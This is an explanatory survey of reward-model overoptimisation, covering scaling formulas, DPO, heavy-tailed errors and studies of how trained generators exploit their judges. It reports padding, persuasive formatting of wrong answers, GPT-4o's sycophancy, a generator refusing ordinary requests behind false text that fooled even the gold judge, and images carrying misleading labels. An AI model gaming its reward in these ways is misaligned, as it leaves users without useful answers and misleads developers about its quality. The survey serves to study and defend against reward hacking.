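For example, if both standard deviations are 1, picking the highest-scoring of 100 outputs gives an average proxy reward of 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8. A perfect judge would have achieved an average quality of 2.5. With 1,000 outputs, the proxy reward rises to 4.6 and quality to 2.3.

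Quality rises by less than the score, but it still rises however noisy the judge is. If the error had nine times the variance of quality, a tenth of every gain in score would still be a gain in quality. Adding a constant to every score does no harm under best-of-n, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

For quality to fall, the highest-scoring outputs have to be worse than those just below them. Suppose a generator produces three kinds of answer:

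| Kind of answer | Frequency | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, but overrated by the judge | 1% | 2 | −1 |

Average quality is 0.09 for a single output. It rises to 0.55 for the best of 16, because most groups of that size contain a good answer and few contain an overrated one. It falls to −0.27 for the best of 100, because a group that large usually contains an overrated answer, which is chosen.

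Other errors produce different curves. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possibilities for best-of-n: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, but some bounded measures produce two. For example, suppose an output that outscores a share $u$ of the others has quality $u-0.5u^{10}+0.1u^{100}$. Average quality then peaks at 0.68 for $n=7$, falls to 0.58 for $n=150$ and climbs back towards 0.60. The theorem does hold if quality has at most one turning point as the score increases. A developer with some gold ratings can then search for the best $n$ without worrying about a second peak.

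### The first careful measurement

Gao and colleagues measured the curve in 2022 with their simulated rater, the 6-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its 100,000 comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a generator, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the original generator averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

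Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The average gold reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\quad\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's flaws counteract that improvement.

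The researchers found these formulas by trying various forms, not by deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so

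$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, so

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

For best-of-n with illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, average quality peaks at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 outputs per prompt. The gain at the peak is 1.25 standard deviations, and with 60,000 outputs it is still 1.16. By the formula, the gain would return to zero at 25 nats, but that would take about 200 billion outputs per prompt, so limits on computing power would stop best-of-n long before its gains disappeared.

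Reinforcement learning can overshoot much more easily, because each update starts from the generator that the last one produced. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d=4.5$, or 20 nats, and falls back to zero at 148 nats.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better outputs and gained less than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

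More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons lowered the loss far more than training longer on the old ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, but one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods' curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

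### Interpreting the curve

Since the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ to regressional error. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to extremal error, because optimisation makes the generator produce outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. They didn't expect models this weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

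Results vary a lot around the averages. The table shows the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Outputs to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
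| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Once the proxy had enough outputs to choose from, it switched from the correct answer, "a sponge", to "a tornado". The gold model also made a mistake by rating "a pothole" above "a sponge". These experiments measure how far a proxy's ratings differ from a larger reward model's, but not how far the larger model's ratings differ from human judgments.

A 2022 experiment on human comparisons, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provides some further evidence. Researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a generator on the first model's scores, its scores from the second model stopped improving after about 150,000 training samples. This test can't detect errors that the two reward models share. If raters in both halves favoured confident answers, for instance, both models would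 learn to favour them too.

The same rise and fall occurs when the judge uses a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a generator trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate, harder medical test around step 240. That score then fell until the run ended at step 600, while the training reward kept climbing to 72%. A generator trained on science questions lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

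### A penalty that works like early stopping

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty was still the most common safeguard against overoptimisation in 2026, and a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found instead that, in their runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold. Its effect on quality was therefore the same as stopping early. A penalty is still useful because the generator settles at some distance, so nobody has to stop the run at the right moment. However, the developer has to guess the right penalty instead. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they tested it with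 only one size of generator and reward model.

Their formula also predicts what happens if developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model along the way. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ every time. Each round gains $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Retraining would therefore add $\beta d\log k$. In the reinforcement learning example above, a second round would add 1.2 to the peak gain of 1.8. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for very short rounds.

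### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared error and a hinge loss respectively. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths. Their gold standard was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

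With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, most of the largest generators peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest, when trained with IPO, hardly declined. A length penalty changed the curves but didn't prevent the fall.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a peak than for any particular formula.

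Quality falls in DPO for a somewhat different reason than in reinforcement learning, where the generator writes new outputs and a reward model misjudges them. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so many different generators can achieve the same loss. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C equally often, and the dataset compares A with B twice, with each winning once. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A generator that gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time, although nobody has judged C.

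Nearly every possible response to a real prompt is absent from the preference data. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability onto responses outside the data. For DPO and SLiC, a generator's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to its win rate, so a developer can't rely on that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

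### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Gao and colleagues observed this but found no clean formula for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, an MIT study from September 2026, derives one.

The theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality over the reference model can't exceed

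$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once for each term in the minimum.

1. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality. For any function $f$, its average under the fine-tuned generator is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference model. Let $f$ be $t$ times the quality of the response, measured from the mean. The reference model chooses without regard to quality, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives a gain of at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
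2. For the data, it counts responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the developer finds the best of $2pM$ responses, and the same method shows that the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. The extra 1 in the formula covers prompts for which no compared response is relevant.

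The limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, with or without a reward model. The researchers also construct a dataset that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of this limit when $K$ and $pM$ are large. The formula suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, since a larger budget can't raise the limit. This explains why gains stop, but not why quality then falls, because the limit stays flat as $K$ increases.

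To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, sampling up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They fitted the curve $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results. In the main test, with the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse (0.803), and growth in proportion to $M$ fitted worse still (0.571).

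However, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990. Over this range $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases only from 2.5 to 3.6, so its curve is nearly straight when plotted against $\log M$. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, the fits for the two smaller proxies dropped to between 0.947 and 0.963, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest.

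The experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The researchers used no human labels. They also selected or reweighted responses from the reference model instead of fine-tuning a generator, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

If the formula holds more widely, the gain grows slowly with extra data. A developer who pays for 100 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 3,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter. The gain itself could grow faster, because the fitted curve has an intercept and the theoretical limit depends on $p$. With $p=0.5\%$ and a large enough KL budget, the same increase in data raises the limit by about half, from $2.6\sigma$ to $4.0\sigma$.

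### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty relies on extreme scores being so rare that a generator must drift far from the reference model to reach them. This assumption fails when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a generator can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

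Fine-tuning can raise the average score with little KL divergence from the reference model by making extremely high scores slightly less rare. Suppose the reference model's output scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so only one output in a billion scores above 1,000. If fine-tuning raises that share to 1%, the average score goes up by at least 10, but the KL divergence is just 0.15 nats. Raising the share of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, either change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

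In the first case, 99% of the outputs come from the same distribution as before. If the extreme scores are errors by the judge, the generator is no better than the reference model despite its excellent average score. The proof shows only that such generators exist, not that training will produce them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a related result without a KL penalty. Normally distributed errors do little harm, but if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality does, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

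One possible remedy is a different measure of drift. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs that have become much more common. Its order-2 version is

$$D_2(\pi,\rho)=\log\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\rho(y)}.$$

In the example above, making a one-in-a-billion output appear 1% of the time gives a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The change involving scores above a million gives a Rényi divergence of 18.4 nats, so going further into the tail now increases the penalty.

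Zhang and colleagues created heavy-tailed rewards artificially by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking but turns a score of 2 into 64, 256 or 1,024. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with GRPO and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With a KL penalty, the gold-standard score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. But they multiplied every penalty by the same constant, and a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty overall.

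Ordinary reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13 nats. A more powerful search might have found worse cases.

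Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes quality rise indefinitely. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors aren't independent of quality, and the features that most inflate a reward model's score also tend to make an output worse.

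## How trained models exploit their judges

A generator can exploit a judge without understanding it, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common. When the judge overrates an output, later batches contain more outputs like it. After a few hundred updates, a feature that first appeared rarely and by chance can appear in nearly every answer. Text generators have learned to pad their answers, format them impressively, flatter the user and, more recently, address the judge instead of the reader. Image generators drift toward strong colours and a few repeated styles.

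### Padding and formatting

Length is easy to exploit because a generator can make any answer longer. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers tended to choose the longer of two answers. The longer answers may often have been better, but a judge that learns this preference will also reward some padding.

Checking facts automatically doesn't remove the problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found padding in FactGRPO, a method that rewards a generator for making claims that a checker can support. The main part of its reward is

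$$\frac{S}{1+T},$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is apparently the total number of claims. An answer with three claims, all supported, earns 0.75, and one with 19 earns 0.95. Another part of the reward is for relevance, but it contributes little, so the generator could raise its reward with claims that had support but no bearing on the question. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the run. The trained generator's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 3.4% to 5.2%. On TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions, its score dropped sharply, whether GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120b did the grading.

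*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a more extreme case, discovered by accident while models were being trained to admit when they don't know an answer. One model's accuracy on SimpleQA, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from about 5% to 95%. But only 6.7% of the answers GPT-4o marked correct, or about 6% of all the answers, contained the reference answer. The model had learned almost nothing about the questions, but it had learned to present wrong answers with headings, bullet points, bold type and background sections, which made GPT-4o more likely to accept them.

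The researchers then switched to a simpler judge for training and never saw the behaviour again with any later model or mix of data. They could diagnose the problem easily because every question had a short reference answer to search for. Essays and advice have no such answer, so the same exploit would be much harder to notice.

A generator trained against a rubric can exploit errors by the judge or gaps in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two using a panel of three strong judges from different model families. In the first case, the training judge gives credit for a criterion that the panel marks as unmet. In the second, the answer meets the criteria, but judges who don't see the rubric rate it worse overall. For example, a medical answer might get credit for a warning it doesn't contain, or it might include every warning on the list but make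 the urgent one hard to find. A more accurate judge would catch only the first answer.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

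OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. During training the model writes new answers that no user has rated, so OpenAI presumably used a learned judge to predict the ratings, although neither account describes one.

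The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the predicted user rating scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.4 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and training will push all such answers toward flattery.

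It is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and thinks this feedback probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' doubts and released the model.

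The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided, in response to what it had seen, to change the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users in the trial preferred the new model, so more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have prevented this. A rating records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, and OpenAI concluded that it had given short-term feedback too much weight. A judge that predicted such ratings perfectly would still have rewarded flattery. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

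### An exploit that fooled the gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before giving a score. The study, conducted at Meta, used a design much like Gao and colleagues' simulated rater. The gold judge, OpenAI's large open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of its grades to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

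The researchers trained two kinds of judge:

- Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the grade immediately.
- Reasoning judges, most with 4 or 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for grades close to the gold judge's.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and took about five days. The generator used 32 GPUs, and a reasoning judge used another 32. The gold judge graded the trained generators on 1,000 new prompts.

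Every generator trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked the reward. Most reached the maximum proxy reward of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

The generator trained with reasoning judges earned high gold scores by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding each refusal with false text that made the judge treat it as the correct response. Its scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly and stayed high, so the reasoning judges at first seemed to solve the problem. The researchers discovered the strategy when they read the answers, and all of the 100 or so examples they inspected used it.

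The gold judge gave top marks to answers that were useless to a person. Because the gold reward never fell, the usual curve would show no overoptimisation. The scores also jumped late, so a run of a few hundred steps would have ended before the exploit became obvious.

The researchers had seen similar tricks in early experiments, so the judge's instructions already contained rules against them. They tried several changes to the instructions, including rules describing this particular strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect the deception.

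The exploit also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether the tested model's answer is better than a fixed baseline's. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scored 89.6% on creative writing. It beat DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and came just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), all much stronger models. On the benchmark's difficult general prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

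Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. Training took about six times as long, and the generator again learned to deceive. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The other two generators trained with single-answer judges scored lower, so the result also depends on the generator. But it shows that a small model can reach the top of a leaderboard without giving useful answers, even if it never trained on that benchmark or its judge.

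### Similar agreement, different results

The experiments also show that a judge's accuracy is a weak indicator of whether it is safe to use in training. The table measures agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the scores aren't percentages of matching grades.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during training |
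|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then collapses |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising, through deception |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Rises less on average |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Collapses more severely |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Collapses |

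The second and third judges agree with the gold judge almost equally well, yet training on the second lowered generators' gold scores, while training on the third raised them. The last two rows show the same contrast at a lower level of agreement. The researchers measured agreement on 738 ordinary examples, which don't include the unusual answers a generator produces after hundreds of updates.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to matter most. A judge that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone was hacked in the usual way, and so was one that imitated only short reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens per answer compared with 982 for long reasoning. Imitation most likely matters because a close copy has the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so a generator that finds a flaw in such a judge has also found one in the gold judge. When the training judge has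 different flaws, the gold judge gives the exploit a low score.

The same failure could occur in any experiment that uses a larger model as the gold standard. A rising gold score is evidence of real improvement only if the gold judge's errors differ from the training judge's, and two language models can easily share errors. In this case, a person could see the failure by reading a few answers.

### Predicting which flaw a generator will find

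Judges usually have several known flaws, and a generator may never discover most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a developer can predict the first one it will exploit. For each flaw, they multiply the rate at which the generator produces the flawed kind of answer before training, $p$, by the rate at which the judge accepts it, $a$. They call the result the flaw's exposure:

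$$\text{exposure}=p\times a.$$

Suppose the generator writes 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of its answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. Another trick gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers, so it is rewarded about 1.2 times. The first trick should take over sooner, even though the judge rejects it at a higher rate.

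To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator on maths problems. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. They tracked 14 known kinds of worthless answer, which contain no real solution but which such judges sometimes accept. The generator produced only 19 of these by itself in 174,760 responses. So before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and all 14 together about a quarter.

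The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited when the share of test answers that used it successfully had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. At least one flaw was exploited in 12 runs, and in all 12 the flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first.

| Score used for the prediction | First flaw named correctly | AUROC |
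|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Generator's production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The last column gives the probability, across the 24 runs with the four main judges, that the score ranks an exploited flaw above an unexploited one. By this measure, the acceptance rate alone does nearly as well as exposure, so exposure's main advantage is in identifying the winning flaw within a run.

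Seeded flaws made up an unrealistically large share of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, so the researchers also ran six smaller tests, each with only two flaws that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the simpler scores gave opposite predictions. They recorded the predictions before training, and exposure's prediction was correct in all six tests.

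All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the generator initially solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains why, because a reward is worth more when the other answers in the group fail. If a share $q$ of the eight answers earns the reward, each successful answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of nearly 2. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, for an advantage of about 0.7. An accepted trick on a hard problem therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence as one on an easy problem. A judge that seems safe on easy problems may not be safe on hard ones.

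Accuracy was again a poor guide to how easily a judge could be exploited. Two of the judges came from the same base model, and one had been fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9%, against 93.3%), but generators exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other only once. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the tricks on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Newer and larger judges can have the same weakness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, rejected nearly every kind of worthless answer but accepted one kind on 85% of problems.

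Fixing one flaw doesn't achieve much if others remain. When the researchers blocked the flaw that had won a run and reran training, another took its place after a delay of just 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the next winner in three of four such runs. Exposure is also less useful later in training. Once one trick fills most of the generator's answers, another that the generator still occasionally produces can replace it if the judge accepts that one more often.

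Lyu and colleagues studied only one small generator, and they planted the flaws themselves. In the three main runs without planted flaws, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The method also needs a list of flaws to measure. A developer could use it to rank known weaknesses before an expensive run, but it wouldn't have revealed the strategy that Llama-3.1-8B learned in the Meta experiments unless someone had already put that strategy on the list.

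Some exploits also spread beyond the questions used in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026), a study of factual question answering, found that when a judge wrongly rewards a form of answer, the generator uses that form on new questions too. Wrongly accepting one particular answer is less dangerous because the effect stays with that question.

The study also found that the generators learned less that was useful than their rewards suggested. In 18 runs, it trained generators with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, as the judge. It compared them with untrained generators that answered "I don't know" equally often, using a vote among 32 of their own answers to decide when. The trained generators scored only 0.3 points higher on average, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer, which the original generators could have done without training.

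### How images go wrong

An image generator can exploit a judge by putting text in the picture. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, a vision-language model provided the reward for prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator sometimes wrote something like the requested number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under a misspelt label for six, and the judge, which could read text in images, relied on the label. In another run, which rewarded images that were hard to compress, the generator eventually produced pure noise.

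With judges of beauty or human preference, the damage is usually to colour, style and variety. DRaFT's animal pictures became nearly identical under the aesthetic predictor, and HPSv3 pushed a much newer generator toward garish colours. These changes are harder to notice than a false label because they begin as improvements. A little more contrast or warm light may please most viewers, but the judge keeps rewarding increases beyond what they would like. Lost variety becomes visible only when many images are viewed together, since each may look good on its own.

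*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) was among the first papers to study the causes. It describes images that converge on the same heavy style, background and sunlight. To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward model and scored its images with others. If the training reward rises while the other scores fall, the generator has probably learned something specific to the reward model it was trained on. The test is quick, but like other comparisons between reward models, it misses any preference they share.

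They propose two causes. One is that the reward depends only on the finished image, while training changes every denoising step. Yan and colleagues made a similar argument about flow matching models in 2026. Zhang and colleagues' answer was to give each step its own reward. A small network looks at the noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the score of the finished image, and the reward for that step is the actual score minus the prediction:

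$$\text{reward at step } t=R(x_0,c)-\hat{R}(x_t,c).$$

If the network predicts 6 from a half-finished image and the final score is 6.5, the remaining steps get credit only for the extra 0.5. PPO's value network does something similar for text. The prediction network takes little compute to run because it reuses the reward model's image features and adds only five layers.

The other proposed cause is primacy bias, a network's tendency to overfit what it learned early in training. Earlier research on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, reduce a network's ability to learn, and recommended resetting them. Zhang and colleagues found that dormant neurons in their prediction network instead limited overoptimisation, and that the active neurons carried the bias. They therefore reset the active neurons at regular intervals so that the network relearns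 its predictions from recent images.

In tests, this method generalised better to other reward models than earlier methods did at a similar training speed, and resetting the active neurons helped further. But it doesn't correct the reward model's flaws. If the reward model gives oversaturated images higher scores, dividing credit more fairly among the steps will still train the generator to produce them, perhaps more slowly.

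### Different limits for different prompts

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, look for the causes in the target of training instead. A prompt for a detailed landscape might allow a score of 0.9, while the best possible picture of a plain grey cube might score only 0.6. To show that such limits vary, they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and compared the ranges of scores. Many methods ignore this and minimise

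$$C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

where $R_k$ are the scores from one or more judges, $w_k$ are their weights and $C$ is the same constant for every prompt. When the cube has reached 0.6, the only way to raise its score further is to exploit the judge, perhaps by adding decoration that nobody requested.

Ba and colleagues blame the shared constant, but that can't be quite right for this formula, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient. Training would proceed the same way with any value of $C$, unless it stopped rewarding images once they reached the target, as some versions of reward backpropagation do. The stronger version of the argument is that the generator gets no signal when an image is already as good as its prompt allows.

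The paper also argues that weak judges are easier to exploit. It measures weakness by how accurately a judge predicts human choices on two datasets. CLIP was right 60.3% of the time and a Human Preference Score model 72.9%. Two newer reward models, ICT and HP, reached 87.6% and 88.5%. Some of that lead may come from familiarity with the data, because ICT and one of the datasets come from the group's earlier work.

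Training on CLIP alone illustrates the danger. The table shows how the average scores changed from those of the original generator.

| Judge | After 200 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, used in training | +3.4% | +7.3% |
| ICT | +0.3% | +6.2% |
| Human Preference Score | −0.1% | −2.8% |
| HP | −0.1% | −4.4% |

When checking for reward hacking, what an outside judge measures can matter as much as its accuracy. ICT is a strong judge by the researchers' definition, but its score rose with CLIP's because both measure agreement with the prompt. Anyone who relied on ICT to check for reward hacking would have seen no problem, even though scores from the two judges of general preference were falling.

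The remedy sets a separate target for each prompt, using several judges together:

1. Generate a set of images for the prompt and score each one with every judge.
2. Find the images that no other image beats, meaning that none scores at least as high with every judge and higher with one. They form the Pareto frontier, and their scores show what is achievable for this prompt.
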